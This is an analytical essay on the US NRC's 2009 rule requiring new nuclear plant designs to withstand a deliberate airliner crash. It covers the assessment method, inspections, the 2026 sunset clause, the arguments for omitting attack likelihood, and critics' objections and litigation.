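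The force changes throughout the impact, as heavier and lighter sections reach the wall and the rest of the aircraft slows down. If the crushing structure pushes back with 5 MN on 50,000 kg that has yet to arrive, again using invented numbers, that part slows by 100 metres per second every second, or 5 metres per second in a twentieth of a second. The calculation therefore proceeds in small steps, updating the speed and the section of aircraft hitting the wall each time. The NRC gives designers the resulting curve of force over time, so they do not have to choose an aircraft and do this calculation themselves.

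Riera's formula assumes a rigid wall. A real wall gives way somewhat, so the formula can overstate the damage. Designers can instead simulate the aircraft and the building together. They model an imaginary aircraft, adjust it until its impact on a rigid wall reproduces the NRC's curve, and then simulate it hitting their own building. Many different imaginary aircraft could produce the same curve, but NEI considers this acceptable as long as the effect on the structure is about the same or worse.

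The computer model of the building then shows how far the concrete and steel deform. Cracked and crushed concrete is acceptable if the structure holds together and its steel lining or shell keeps the barrier closed. NEI checked its failure limits against impact tests at Sandia National Laboratories, but it warns that new kinds of structure may fail in ways that earlier tests did not cover, so they may need their own tests.

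The buildings that house pumps, power supplies and controls are usually weaker than the containment, and simulating every possible strike on them would take a very long time. Designers first set aside the parts that other structures shield, provided the design fixes the position of those structures. For the rest, they use simple rules for how wide a path the aircraft clears and how many walls stop it. NEI derived these rules from a limited number of detailed studies of existing plants, and both values are withheld. The rules apply only to buildings with similar walls, so a designer whose walls differ significantly has to work out new rules.

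### Shock and fire

The impact also sends vibrations through the building. Safety equipment already has to withstand earthquakes, but an aircraft impact shakes it at much higher frequencies, so passing an earthquake test is not enough. NEI sorts equipment by how much shaking it can take, with computers and relays in the most fragile group and valves in the sturdiest. For each group, the analyst assumes that equipment within a set distance of the impact fails. These distances are withheld from the public. The analyst measures them along walls and floors because the shock travels through the structure.

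Fire can do damage well beyond the area the aircraft reaches. NEI assumes that a fire outside the buildings is short and that firefighters can usually get to it. If fuel gets inside, it first burns as a fireball, whose pressure can force open doors and ducts and let the fire into neighbouring rooms. The analyst traces the fire from room to room until it meets barriers that can withstand both the pressure and several hours of burning. Staff cannot enter the burning areas during that time. The analyst assumes that electrical equipment and cables in the fire's path, but outside the areas of physical damage and shock, work for five minutes and then fail.

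This treatment is deliberately simple and in most cases probably overstates the loss, since a real fire would not destroy every cable in its path. But a burning cable can also send false signals that switch on equipment elsewhere. NEI considers this too complex to predict for every fire area, so it relies instead on the separation between sets of safety equipment, other fire studies that plants must do, and the plans for large fires.

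### Which cooling equipment survives

The analyst lays the physical, shock and fire damage over a plan of the plant and assumes that everything in the combined area has failed. Water from broken pipes may disable more equipment. A pump outside the area also fails if its power cable runs through the area. If the applicant does not yet know where a cable will run, the analyst normally has to assume that it is damaged, unless there is good reason to place it outside the area. Finally, the analyst checks whether the surviving equipment meets the success criteria for cooling the core and the spent fuel.

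Consider an invented plant with a containment, a separate fuel building that holds the spent fuel pool, and two equipment buildings, one to the east and one to the west. Each equipment building contains a complete set of cooling equipment, and either set can cool both the core and the spent fuel. In the first draft of the design, the cables for the eastern set run through the western building. The assessment produces these results:

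| Building hit | Core cooled? | Containment intact? | Spent fuel cooled? | Pool intact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Fuel building | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Pass |
| East | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| West | No | No | No | Yes | Fail |

When the aircraft hits the fuel building, the pool leaks, but the surviving equipment supplies enough water to keep the spent fuel cooled. The design therefore passes, even though the NRC prefers that the pool stay intact.

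When the aircraft hits the western building, the plant loses the western set of equipment and the cables for the eastern set, leaving nothing to cool the core. The aircraft does not touch the containment, but in this example the melting core raises the pressure inside it beyond the limit before anyone can control it, so the containment is not intact under NEI's definition. The pool holds its water, but this cannot make up for the failure to protect the core.

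The designer could move the eastern cables out of the western building. The eastern set would then survive that strike and cool both the core and the spent fuel, so the design would pass for all four strikes. If the eastern set started automatically, the operators would also have less to do under the new layout.

NEI would have the designer first consider stronger outer walls or a structure that blocks the impact, then moving equipment out of the damaged area and strengthening inner walls, and last changing the cooling systems themselves. Keeping the aircraft out is the most dependable approach because it avoids most of the fire analysis. But rerouting cables during design can be far cheaper than thickening a building's walls, and NEI found in studies of existing plants that moving a few key cables might be enough to save a means of cooling.

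### How the NRC checks the assessment

The applicant describes the protective features in the safety analysis report, the main technical document in an application, and explains how they meet the acceptance criteria. The applicant does not submit the full assessment, which stays at its offices or those of its contractors, where the NRC can inspect it.

The NRC therefore checks the applicant's description and the underlying assessment separately. Licensing reviewers read the description and decide whether it explains the features clearly and whether the applicant set up the assessment reasonably. If the description is inadequate, they can ask for more information or look at the assessment itself. Inspectors examine the underlying work, but the agency can approve a design without waiting for their conclusion.

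The inspectors' instructions, NRC's *Aircraft Impact Assessment* (2020), allow about 1,200 hours for an inspection and another 328 hours of contractor help. Inspectors check that the applicant used the NRC's force curve and the approved failure limits, that the computer program had been tested on this kind of problem, and that a qualified structural analyst did the work. They also look at whether a finer model or a longer simulation would have changed the answer. The NRC wants inspections done early enough for applicants to act on the results during the licensing review.

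These inspections are a serious technical check, but the NRC states in capital letters on its page *Aircraft Impact Assessment (AIA) Inspections* that they were "limited in scope" and do not endorse an applicant's overall assessment. The inspections have continued in recent years. NRC's *2025 Aircraft Impact Assessment (AIA) Inspection Reports* (2025) lists one for NuScale Power, a company that designs small reactors, dated March 14.

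An applicant who does not do an assessment violates the rule, and the NRC can treat an inadequate one as a violation. The usual penalties for false information and deliberate misconduct also apply.

In a licensing hearing, members of the public cannot contest the adequacy of the assessment, because the applicant does not have to submit it. They can argue that the design fails the acceptance criteria, but only by claiming that the analyses are technically unacceptable or that the features do not reduce operator actions. The technical argument seems hard to make well without access to the calculations, and critics of the rule have objected to its limits on public scrutiny.

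Anyone can also comment when the NRC proposes to certify a design, or later petition the agency to amend the certification. Someone who believes that a licensed plant's assessment is poor can petition for enforcement. The NRC makes the decision in each case.

Once the NRC has certified a design under the rule, it treats the matter as settled, including whether the designer should have added other protective features. In 2007 the agency proposed leaving that question open, but it changed its mind because it had already treated other technical matters as settled in earlier certifications.

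### Changes to the design and the end of the rule

Paragraph (c) of the rule covers later changes that can gradually weaken a plant's protection, such as cutting a doorway in an important wall or moving a cable. An owner who changes a feature credited in the safety analysis report must consider the effect on the original assessment and describe how the plant still meets the acceptance criteria. The owner does not have to repeat the whole assessment. It may be enough to show that the original calculation already covers the change, or that the new arrangement protects the plant equally well.

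A certified design is harder to change because the NRC must amend the regulation that contains it. An individual owner who wants to depart from the design follows the procedure in that regulation. To allow later checks, owners must keep the assessment until the NRC terminates the plant's license.

The sunset clause in paragraph (d) applies to the whole section. The NRC (2026) added it after a presidential order, Executive Order 14270, told the agency to put expiry dates on regulations. The agency had first tried to add the clause through a faster procedure, publishing a rule on December 3, 2025, that gave the public until January 2 to object.

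To keep the rule beyond April 8, 2027, the NRC must invite public comment on its costs and benefits, consider the responses, and decide to extend it. The new end date can be no more than five years ahead.

As written, the clause would end both the duty to assess new designs and the duty to check later changes. Owners whose duty comes directly from paragraph (c) could then alter a wall or cable route without considering an airliner impact, unless another requirement applied. Plants that use a certified design may still be bound by the rules for design changes in that design's own regulation, which the lapse of 10 CFR 50.150 would not by itself remove.

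## The case for requiring resistance without estimating likelihood

The NRC never set out its full case for the 2009 method in one place. It gave its reasons partly in the notice that issued the rule and partly in a long set of replies to public comments, and a defender has to supply some of the steps in between. The central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone could deliberately crash an airliner into a nuclear plant, and the damage could be severe.
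2. Nobody can estimate how often this will happen well enough to base a design on the answer.
3. Engineers can calculate what a given crash would do to a given plant.
4. Protection costs much less while a plant is still on paper than after construction.
5. Therefore, designers should show that a new plant could withstand such a crash, without first estimating how likely it is.

The second premise is the contentious one. Pilgrim Watch, a group concerned with the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, had argued that a probabilistic approach cannot deal with malicious crashes, because they are premeditated acts by intelligent adversaries looking for weaknesses. The NRC agreed only that malicious use of an aircraft "may not be determinable through a probabilistic approach", and gave this as one reason designers should take a crash into account.

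The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that the protection is worth its cost even if attacks are very rare. The NRC relied mostly on the fourth premise to support this, and critics of the rule's cost dispute it.

### How a design can reduce a risk of unknown size

Splitting the risk into three parts makes the argument clearer:

risk = attack rate × chance of damage if attacked × consequence

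The attack rate is the number of deliberate crashes into the plant per year. "Damage" here means the plant fails the rule's acceptance criteria, and the consequence is the resulting harm, in lives or money.

Suppose that a first draft of a design has a 20% chance of damage if an airliner hits it, that better walls and cable routes reduce this to 2%, and that damage would cost $100 billion. With these invented numbers, the expected loss for two very different attack rates is:

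| Attack rate | Loss per year, first draft | Loss per year, improved design | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | $20 million | $2 million | 90% |
| Once in 10 million years | $2,000 | $200 | 90% |

The improved design removes 90% of the risk in both rows, so the designer can usefully improve the middle term without knowing the first, the attack rate. But the reduction in risk is 10,000 times larger in the first row, so the attack rate still matters to anyone deciding whether the improvement is worth its cost. The NRC also left the attack rate out of its cost analysis, which listed lower risks to public health and property among the benefits but did not quantify them because doing so was difficult.

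It is easy to confuse the chance that a spent fuel pool fails when an aircraft hits it with the annual chance that an aircraft damages it. Cape Downwinders, a Cape Cod group, wrote that an NRC study gave a 75% likelihood that a pool would fail catastrophically after a direct hit. The NRC replied that it could not confirm this figure, and that the study put significant pool damage from aircraft at between 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ and 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ per year. But the study was about accidents, so its annual figures already account for how rare accidental crashes are. A pool could have a tiny annual figure and still fail almost every time an aircraft hit it.

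The table's figures also depend on the attack rate staying the same when the plant gets stronger. If attackers avoid strong plants, the improved plant benefits by more than 90%, although someone else may be attacked instead. Two commenters objected that the rule would steer terrorists toward older plants. The NRC answered that it did not know what attackers consider when they choose a nuclear plant. In the same reply, it suggested that better security might make the whole fleet less attractive than other civilian targets. That may be true, but the agency had said it could not make such guesses about attackers.

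### Why an attack rate would mislead

The record of past attacks is not much of a guide to the threat over the 60 years that the NRC, in estimating the rule's costs, assumed a newly licensed plant would run. In August 2001, that record contained almost no attacks like those of September 11. A month later, it included four hijacked aircraft, all from a single plot. In its replies to comments, the agency accepted that the terrorist threat to existing plants was unpredictable even over the next 10 to 20 years.

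Defenses also affect the record of past attacks. A decade without attacks might mean that nobody was trying, or that locked cockpit doors and intelligence work had stopped people who were. Relaxing those defenses would be safe only in the first case. A defender of the rule can infer this from Pilgrim Watch's point about intelligent adversaries, but the NRC did not state it explicitly.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, however, declined to treat better aviation security as a reason to drop the proposal. Kent Halac, a private citizen and the only commenter to oppose an assessment, argued that hardened cockpit doors and similar measures had already made a successful attack less likely. The agency agreed with him about the measures but issued the rule anyway. In its 2026 defense of the sunset clause, it gave the same kind of evidence much more weight.

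These arguments show that a single precise attack rate would be unreliable, but not that nothing can be known about the rate. Intelligence analysts could offer a range, and the NRC already lets designers use expert panels to judge crash damage. A defender can reply that engineers can check their judgements about concrete and fire against tests, whereas nobody can run trials to find out how often terrorists choose nuclear plants. That is a good reply to someone who wants the attack rate to determine how thick a wall should be, but a weaker one to someone who only wants a rough range to help decide whether to have the rule at all.

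### Why act at the design stage

If the NRC waited for better evidence about attacks, it might well arrive after a plant was finished, when the owner could no longer make changes cheaply. The NRC itself argued only that changes become harder to make later.

The agency had in mind protections that its studies of operating reactors had shown to be valuable: reinforced concrete walls, distance between duplicate safety systems, varied power supplies, and interior compartments with pressure-resistant walls and doors. Several of these are largely matters of layout, as is the spacing of penetrations, so they should add little cost if the designer includes them from the start. The argument is weaker for a thicker outer wall, which requires spending more on concrete and steel even then.

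AREVA, the power company UniStar Nuclear Energy and New York State's homeland security office also argued for acting early because settling the matter once for each design, instead of in every license application, would keep plants more alike and make licensing less uncertain. AREVA and UniStar had a commercial interest in this view. UniStar told the NRC that AREVA's new reactor, the U.S. EPR, was already designed to be inherently more robust. A rule that applied to everyone would therefore probably have cost their competitors more.

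### Why rely on the building more than on people

The NRC expected that improvements to a new design might be even more effective than the operator actions that existing plants depend on. A wall, for example, does not need anyone to react in time.

Analysts disagree about how reliably operators would carry out even a response they have practised, and it is probably harder to judge what people would do in a plant that is on fire. For example, when a boiling water reactor fails to shut down rapidly, its safety depends heavily on what the operators do next. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* found that owners' risk assessments used very different assumptions about how reliably operators would respond. The plants had similar designs, procedures and training, so the operators' reliability should not have varied so much.

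Even so, the NRC did not expect built-in features alone to deal with all the effects of a crash.

### A known target, and what designers learn

Because the crash is fixed, designers know what they have to achieve. The NRC said criteria based on a plant's functions provide "a benchmark" for deciding whether a design complies. The agency also assumed that certifying a design would take about four years. A requirement that followed each new intelligence report could change several times in that period. AREVA and NEI supported keeping the crash scenario separate from threat assessments.

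Predictability is a good argument for specifying some fixed crash, but it does not help to choose which one. A rule that specified far too small an aircraft would be just as predictable for designers. Predictability by itself also does not rule out using frequency, since the screening level for accidental crashes is a fixed number too. But to apply that level to attacks, a designer would first need an attack rate, which the applicant and the NRC could dispute indefinitely.

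The NRC considered better knowledge to be the rule's "key benefit". An assessment shows designers a plant's weak points while they can still correct them, and operators can later write emergency procedures that account for any that remain. They gain this knowledge even if no attack ever comes, so the benefit does not depend on the attack rate. However, this benefit is a better argument for requiring an assessment than for requiring the design to pass, because the 2007 proposal, which had no firm pass mark, would have produced much of the same knowledge.

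### Which parts of the rule are deterministic

The rule is deterministic about the event but leaves the designer free to use probabilities when analysing what happens next:

| Question | Who answers it, and how |
|---|---|
| Does an attack happen? | The NRC assumes that it does |
| What hits the plant? | The NRC specifies the aircraft, fuel, speed and angle |
| What does the crash damage? | The designer works this out by deterministic or probabilistic methods, or with expert judgement |
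| Is the result good enough? | The NRC requires the design to keep certain functions |

The NRC wrote that the realistic analyses may be "either deterministic or probabilistic". A designer could therefore estimate the chance that a fireball bursts open a door and use that estimate to trace the fire's spread. But the designer could not multiply that chance by the probability of an attack and conclude that the door did not matter.

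The rule also sets no minimum probability of success. If a designer calculated a 95% chance that the core would stay cooled after the specified crash, the rule's wording would not settle whether that was enough. NEI's standard method largely avoids the question by treating everything in the damaged area as lost, so most of the analysis is likely to be deterministic in practice as well, although the regulation does not require this.

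### Whether choosing a crash implies a likelihood

One objection is that the NRC must have had some view of likelihood, or it could not have chosen an airliner over a meteorite. The agency's own statements are good evidence for this. The NRC said it had required designers to consider large commercial aircraft, and not other kinds of air attack, partly because of its evaluation of the "current and projected threat environment". Intelligence and military agencies had contributed to that evaluation. NRC staff had also interviewed pilots and studied flight simulations to assess how well a terrorist could hit a low building.

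In the press release announcing the rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also called a crash an "unlikely event" and said it expected other federal agencies' work to "effectively preclude" one.

The objection is partly correct, because the NRC did judge that a hijacked airliner was plausible enough to plan for, and that a certain speed and angle were reasonable for the pilots who might be flying it. But neither judgement requires estimating an annual rate of attacks. Someone can think a hijacked airliner more plausible than a hijacked bomber without knowing whether to expect one attack in 100 years or one in 100,000.

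The rule therefore still relies on a judgement of likelihood, though it avoids a numerical estimate of the attack rate. One disadvantage is that the NRC has not published that judgement in enough detail for anyone to challenge it. Outsiders cannot tell how implausible an attack must be before the agency leaves it out, or what would persuade the agency to leave out the airliner. The NRC said in 2009 that it would not link the crash to threat assessments, but that it could reconsider the details if the threat changed, so the Commission can override this default.

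The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made its position even less clear when it answered an objection based on the exemption for enemy attacks. It said that the rule was about aircraft impacts "regardless of whether they are intentional or unintentional". That may help with the legal problem, but it does not explain why the rule requires resistance without calculating a frequency. The NRC already screened accidental crashes by frequency, so only the possibility of a deliberate one explains the different approach.

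### How earlier rules used frequency

The NRC described the aircraft rule as consistent with its earlier treatment of beyond-design-basis events, citing among its examples a 1985 policy on severe accidents, meaning accidents worse than those in the design basis. The agency said that in this policy it had told designers to make new plants safer in such accidents than earlier plants, while finding that existing plants posed no undue risk. The aircraft rule has the same structure, which helps explain why the NRC could ask more of new plants without declaring the old ones unsafe. The precedent has no bearing on whether the rule should leave out the frequency of attacks.

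The rules on station blackout and failure to shut down are more useful comparisons, and in both cases the NRC started from frequencies. Rubin (1988), an NRC report on station blackout, cited concern about how often plants lose outside power and about failures of their emergency diesel generators. In a paper on failure to shut down, NRC staff told the commissioners that a 1980 review had suggested that severe failures might be expected at an "unacceptably high" frequency. The staff could calculate such a frequency from the number of disturbances and the reliability of the shutdown system, even if no such accident had occurred.

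Like the aircraft rule, the station blackout rule assumes that the event happens. It requires the plant to cope with a blackout for a set time, in practice generally 4 or 8 hours. But under 10 CFR 50.63, that time depends partly on how often the plant can expect to lose outside power, so frequency helps determine how hard the test is. The NRC also had a numerical expectation for the rule as a whole. Its *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* compared an expected reduction in core damage frequency of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) with an estimated actual reduction of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

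The failure-to-shut-down rule, issued in 1984, gives defenders of the aircraft rule stronger support. NRC staff wanted dangerous failures to happen no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years. The shutdown system probably fails less than once in every 10,000 times a plant needs it, but experts disagreed considerably about the true figure. According to the NRC, this uncertainty, together with how strongly the risk depended on the figure, was a major factor in its decision to adopt the rule. The agency therefore required new equipment partly because it could not be sure dangerous failures were rare enough.

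Years of further experience did not remove the uncertainty. In a later review, the NRC estimated the chance of failure on each demand at between 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, a 32-fold range. Plants by then had about 0.5 automatic shutdowns per reactor-year, so the estimates implied one failure in about 35,000 to 1.1 million reactor-years. These figures do not account for backup equipment that might prevent damage.

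Still, this uncertainty differs in kind from the uncertainty about attacks. Analysts could build up the estimate from records of how often circuit breakers and other parts fail, and nobody was trying to make those parts fail at the worst moment. The range should gradually narrow with more years of operation, but the range for attacks might not narrow at all after more years without one, because the attackers and their methods can change.

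The NRC could also check afterwards whether the older rules had worked. Automatic shutdowns, each of which is a chance for the shutdown system to fail, fell from about 4 per reactor-year in 1983 to 0.5 from 1997 onward. In a 2003 review of the station blackout rule, the NRC concluded that new regulations or their supporting documents should include quantitative objectives so that it could evaluate them later. In 2009, it issued the aircraft rule without a numerical objective for risk. Inspectors can check whether a design meets the acceptance criteria, which is evidence about the middle term, but the NRC has no comparable way to measure how much total risk the rule removed.

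The two reactor rules are good precedents for acting on an unlikely event when the numbers are uncertain, but they do not justify leaving out its frequency altogether. The design basis threat is a closer precedent for doing so because its definition also omits frequency.

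## The case that the rule is too weak

Almost all the critics who wanted a stronger rule agreed with the NRC that designers should assume a crash. They disagreed with it about which plants should have to comply, how much of a plant should have to survive, and how far outsiders should be able to check the result. Most of their written objections concern the 2007 proposal, and the NRC had met some of them by the time it issued the final rule. There were also fewer separate arguments than letters, because Greenpeace adopted the Union of Concerned Scientists' comments and Sierra Club's *Comments Proposed Rule RIN 3150-AL19* (2007) endorsed those of four other groups.

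### Gaps in the 2007 proposal

David Lochbaum and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, writing on behalf of five other groups as well, made the most detailed technical criticism. In *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2007), they warned that exempting the four certified designs would weaken the rule for every other design too. A vendor who found a useful but expensive improvement would have to compete with companies that had never had to look for one. The NRC accepted that this disincentive might exist, though it expected demand for tougher plants to offset it. It eventually applied the rule to all new plants.

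Lochbaum and Lyman also had a historical reason to distrust voluntary improvements. A 1981 study for the NRC, with advice from reactor vendors, identified ways to make plants harder to sabotage, such as putting the emergency diesel generators on different sides of the site and moving the control room and spent fuel pool into stronger buildings. According to Lochbaum and Lyman, the study found the changes feasible, beneficial and cost-effective, yet none of the four designs the NRC certified between 1997 and 2006 reflected them. The NRC replied that designers and its own reviewers should know about the study, but declined to make designers use it.

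Lochbaum and Lyman's other main complaint was that the 2007 proposal required protection only "to the extent practicable". They feared that a designer could reject a very large gain in security by citing a trivial drawback, such as thicker outer walls letting less heat out of a building, and that designers would keep concluding from their assessments that no change was needed. Lyman was blunter in a news story reposted as Three Mile Island Alert's *Nuclear Safety Rule Ignites Strong Reactions*: "They are trying to conceal that they really aren't doing anything." The final rule largely met this objection. A designer can still reject a feature that would make the plant less safe in other ways, but must then find another way to meet the rule's requirements.

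Lochbaum and Lyman proposed their own test, based on the rules the NRC adopted after the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The designer would divide the plant into impact zones. For each zone, the designer would assume that a crash disabled everything in it and check whether the remaining equipment could shut the reactor down safely and keep it that way.

The NRC agreed that assessments should use a similar method, and NEI's maps of combined damage resemble it. But a plant that lost all core cooling can still pass the NRC's test if the containment stays intact, whereas it would fail Lochbaum and Lyman's.

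### Whether a foreseeable attack belongs in the design basis

Greenpeace (2007) called the NRC's decision to treat the crash as a beyond-design-basis event "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for overturning an agency's decision. It pointed out that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, claimed he had first proposed hijacking ten aircraft and crashing some into nuclear plants. This is one man's account of a plan he did not carry out, but if it is true, someone able to organise such an attack had already considered nuclear plants as targets.

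Greenpeace also cited a precedent. In the 1980s the Committee to Bridge the Gap and the Nuclear Control Institute asked the NRC to protect plants against truck bombs. The NRC refused, saying it knew of no such threat and would have enough warning if one appeared. In February 1993 an intruder drove a station wagon into the Three Mile Island plant, and bombers attacked the World Trade Center with a vehicle bomb. The NRC issued a truck-bomb rule in 1994. Greenpeace argued that the September 11 attacks should have changed the agency's mind about airliners in the same way.

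The NRC replied that it had settled the design basis threat in 2007 and that Greenpeace had offered nothing new. It added that the threat definition affects only security programs, whereas the aircraft rule concerns the design of the building. That leaves open whether the crash itself should be a design basis event, a category that includes events unrelated to security, such as pipe breaks.

Several of the critics' other demands depend on this classification. If the NRC treated an aircraft crash as a design basis event, conservative assumptions and the strictest quality standards would apply, and the agency would lose its main reason for rejecting a radiation limit. If it also found that measures against a crash were necessary for adequate protection of the public, it could not use cost as a reason to exempt existing plants.

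Of the commissioners, Jaczko came closest to the critics' position. In a December 2006 letter to Congress, the NRC (2006) said it would encourage, but not require, designers already under review to submit a safety and security assessment, and noted that Jaczko disagreed with the letter's substance. He then proposed a fast rulemaking to require all new plants to withstand a large airliner. The Commission rejected this on April 5, 2007, and chose to deal with the matter through the staff's broader security proposal, according to a memo from Andrew Bates, its acting secretary.

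Jaczko cast the only dissenting vote when the Commission chose Klein's weaker version later that month, according to *Safety-design rules approved for nuke plants*, another news story reposted by Three Mile Island Alert. He said the decision put the agency in an "untenable position". The 2009 rule included most of what he had proposed.

### The petition for barriers

The Committee to Bridge the Gap petitioned the NRC (PRM-73-12) to add protection against air attack to the design basis threat. It proposed "beamhenge", the shield of steel beams and cables. The NRC rejected the request in early 2007, when it issued the new threat rule. According to a story reposted by Three Mile Island Alert, the NRC left hijacked airliners to the military and the Federal Aviation Administration. But the shield would matter only if those agencies had failed to stop an airliner.

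The committee submitted the petition again as a comment on the aircraft rule. Other groups and the New York Attorney General's office made a more modest request, that designers be required to assess ways of preventing an impact, such as barriers, camouflage and smoke screens. The NRC refused this too. It said the rule assumes the aircraft hits the plant, so a designer could choose to add a barrier but did not have to consider one.

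The NRC gave four reasons against requiring barriers: a crash was a beyond-design-basis event, it was unlikely, nobody had proved that barriers would work, and their benefits probably would not justify their cost. It is strange to cite low likelihood in a rule that stops designers from making the same argument. The doubts about effectiveness and cost are more persuasive, but the agency judged the cost qualitatively and published no figures. Elsewhere in its replies, it took no position on the effectiveness, practicality or cost of other suggested features, including wire mesh over buildings.

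### Public Citizen v. NRC

Critics also challenged the design basis threat rule in court. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided the case, *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall, 2009), on July 24, 2009, eleven days after the aircraft impact rule took effect. The petitioners were the advocacy group Public Citizen, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and the State of New York, with California supporting them. They argued that the NRC had acted arbitrarily and unlawfully by leaving air attacks out of the threat rule and rejecting part of the barrier petition. They also claimed that the agency had broken the National Environmental Policy Act by failing to consider an airborne attack in its environmental assessment.

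Public Citizen argued in its brief that the threat rule should not depend on what a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against. On this view, the NRC had defined the threat by what the guards could handle, instead of basing a plant's required protection on the threat.

The court denied the petition. According to ELR's legal summary, *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), Congress had directed the NRC only to "consider" air attacks when it revised the threat rule. Courthouse News reported that the judges accepted the agency's position that guards cannot be expected to engage every threat. They reasoned that adequate protection does not mean "absolute protection" and that plants need not defend against "each and every" attack. They acknowledged that the NRC had adopted protections against vehicle bombs after 1993, but considered aircraft a different case. Judge Hall wrote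 the court's opinion, and Judge Thomas dissented in part.

The court ruled that the NRC could lawfully leave airliners out of the threat rule. A court reviewing an agency's decision considers whether the agency stayed within its powers and gave adequate reasons, not whether the decision was wise. The case also did not concern the aircraft impact rule, so the court did not decide how strong a new plant's buildings should be.

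The same court had ruled against the NRC three years earlier, in a case about a planned spent fuel store. According to Mondaq's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the agency had refused to consider terrorism in its environmental review, partly on the grounds that analysing the probability of an attack would be meaningless. The New York Attorney General's office cited this ruling when it demanded a full environmental impact statement for the aircraft rule.

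The NRC answered that the earlier case was about licensing a facility, and that a rule adding protection would not significantly harm the environment. That is a reasonable answer to New York. Still, the agency had used the difficulty of estimating an attack's probability as a reason to leave attacks out of its analysis for the spent fuel store, but as a reason to include them for new reactors.

### Operating plants and their spent fuel

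The US had 104 operating reactors at the time, and the rule applied to none of them. The Nuclear Energy Information Service, an Illinois group, compared this to reinforcing only the port side of ships after the Titanic sank. The New York Attorney General's office and others argued that published studies showed existing plants were vulnerable, and that the NRC had not reconciled those studies with its own unpublished ones.

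One published study, by Argonne National Laboratory in 1982, found that a Boeing 707 hitting a plant at 103 metres per second (about 230 miles an hour) would have a more severe effect than an earthquake. It also described how a crash could cause a core melt without breaching the containment, by knocking out both outside power and the emergency generators. Greenpeace quoted the study at length to counter official statements that stressed the strength of containment buildings.

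The NRC repeated that existing plants were adequately protected. The Illinois group objected that the plans for large fires and explosions dealt with damage only after it occurred, and compared this to leaving out a containment because there was an evacuation plan. The agency rejected the comparison because it was not removing any existing safety feature. That is true, but it does not answer the group's main point, that a plan for coping with damage is a poor substitute for preventing it.

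The critics did change the NRC's reasoning. In 2007 the agency based its finding of adequate protection partly on the work of other federal, state and local bodies. The Illinois group cited tests in which airport screeners missed 60% of simulated explosives in Chicago and 75% in Los Angeles. The NRC considered the tests largely irrelevant because a bomb in hand luggage would add little to the force of a crash. But it agreed that its finding should not depend on other agencies and removed the reference to them. In 2026 it relied on other agencies' work again when it defended the sunset clause.

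Spent fuel makes the exemption harder to defend because, as Pilgrim Watch pointed out, old reactors have tons of it and a new one starts with little. The group cited a 2006 study in which the physicist Jan Beyea examined the cancers and economic losses that could follow a release of radioactive cesium from the pool at the Pilgrim plant. The NRC again cited the damage plans and did not respond to the comparison between old and new plants. It also declined to cover dry casks, the containers that hold older spent fuel outside the pool, because separate regulations apply to them.

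The best argument for the exemption is that altering a finished plant is expensive. But NEI's example of rerouting a few key cables suggests that some improvements don't require moving a wall or a pool. The NRC could have required owners to look for such changes without requiring them to rebuild.

### How much has to survive, and with what margin

None of the comment letters directly criticized the final two-part test, because the NRC adopted it after the comment period. The objection to the test is that a design can pass after losing either core cooling or the containment, even though the NRC described the rule as an extension of "defense in depth", the principle that a plant should have several layers of protection.

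The NRC accepted the industry's answer that either a cooled core or an intact containment is enough. If the core stays cooled, it releases little radioactivity even if the containment is damaged. If cooling fails, the containment's designers already have to consider a core melt. The Argonne study gave a reason to doubt this second point. After a core melt without electricity, pressure would probably build up until the containment released far more radiation than the siting guidelines allow. NEI's pressure limit addresses this danger, but only if people can restore cooling in time.

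Amy Coldren, a private citizen, wanted the NRC to enforce the radiation guidelines and to assume that no outside help would arrive for 72 hours. The NRC rejected the radiation limit and did not respond separately to the 72-hour assumption. Her proposal would have tested the whole outcome, including how long help takes to reach a damaged site.

The critics said less about realistic analysis, although it removes much of the usual safety margin. Lochbaum and Lyman accepted that designers need not apply the single-failure criterion, under which a plant must cope with a design basis event even if one more component fails. The NRC defended realistic analysis partly because the crash was a beyond-design-basis event and partly to keep the rule from becoming "cost-prohibitive". The agency could instead have assumed the same crash and required designs to pass with a stated margin.

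Three Mile Island Alert, a Pennsylvania group, wanted the NRC to credit protective features only after someone had built and tested them. The NRC replied that most applicants would be designers, who could not reasonably build and test each feature first. It added that its testing requirements for design basis equipment did not apply to features that served only the aircraft rule. The first point is convincing, but the second means a feature may lack both a generous margin in the calculation and the tests that might reveal a mistake.

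The critics also objected to relying on operators. Coldren and another private citizen, Kent Halac, asked the NRC to specify the baseline from which a design had to reduce operator actions. The NRC explained that fewer actions meant fewer chances for human error, but it set no numerical measure.

Beyond Nuclear and Pilgrim Watch argued that owners of existing plants were replacing fire barriers with manual actions, the opposite of the rule's aim for new plants. Three Mile Island Alert added that the local plant had needed outside help with several small fires. The NRC said these complaints were outside the scope of the rule. But they bear on its decision to exempt existing plants, which rests on the assumption that staff can carry out their plans during a much larger fire.

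### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Greenpeace accepted that the NRC had to keep some details secret. But it argued that the agency had lost the public's trust and should publish meaningful criteria, so that people could tell whether the NRC was just approving whatever the industry submitted. As an example, Greenpeace complained that a secret letter from NEI had influenced the proposal. The NRC replied that the letter had been public since January 2007, so Greenpeace was wrong about that. Its request for criteria was reasonable, though, and the final rule included some.

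Coldren argued that the crash parameters should be public too, because such figures for the September 11 attacks were already in official reports. The aircraft that hit the Pentagon, for example, weighed about 180,000 pounds and was flying at 530 miles an hour. She also objected that the NRC had put its figures in guidance, which designers do not legally have to follow.

The NRC answered that its figures describe the impact as well as the aircraft, and that it wanted attackers to have to guess them. It conceded that the guidance was not binding, but said that a designer who used other figures would have to justify them and would probably face a longer review. The agency also said that outside experts had been free to propose their own figures. Those experts, however, could not know whether the crash they proposed was more or less severe than the NRC's.

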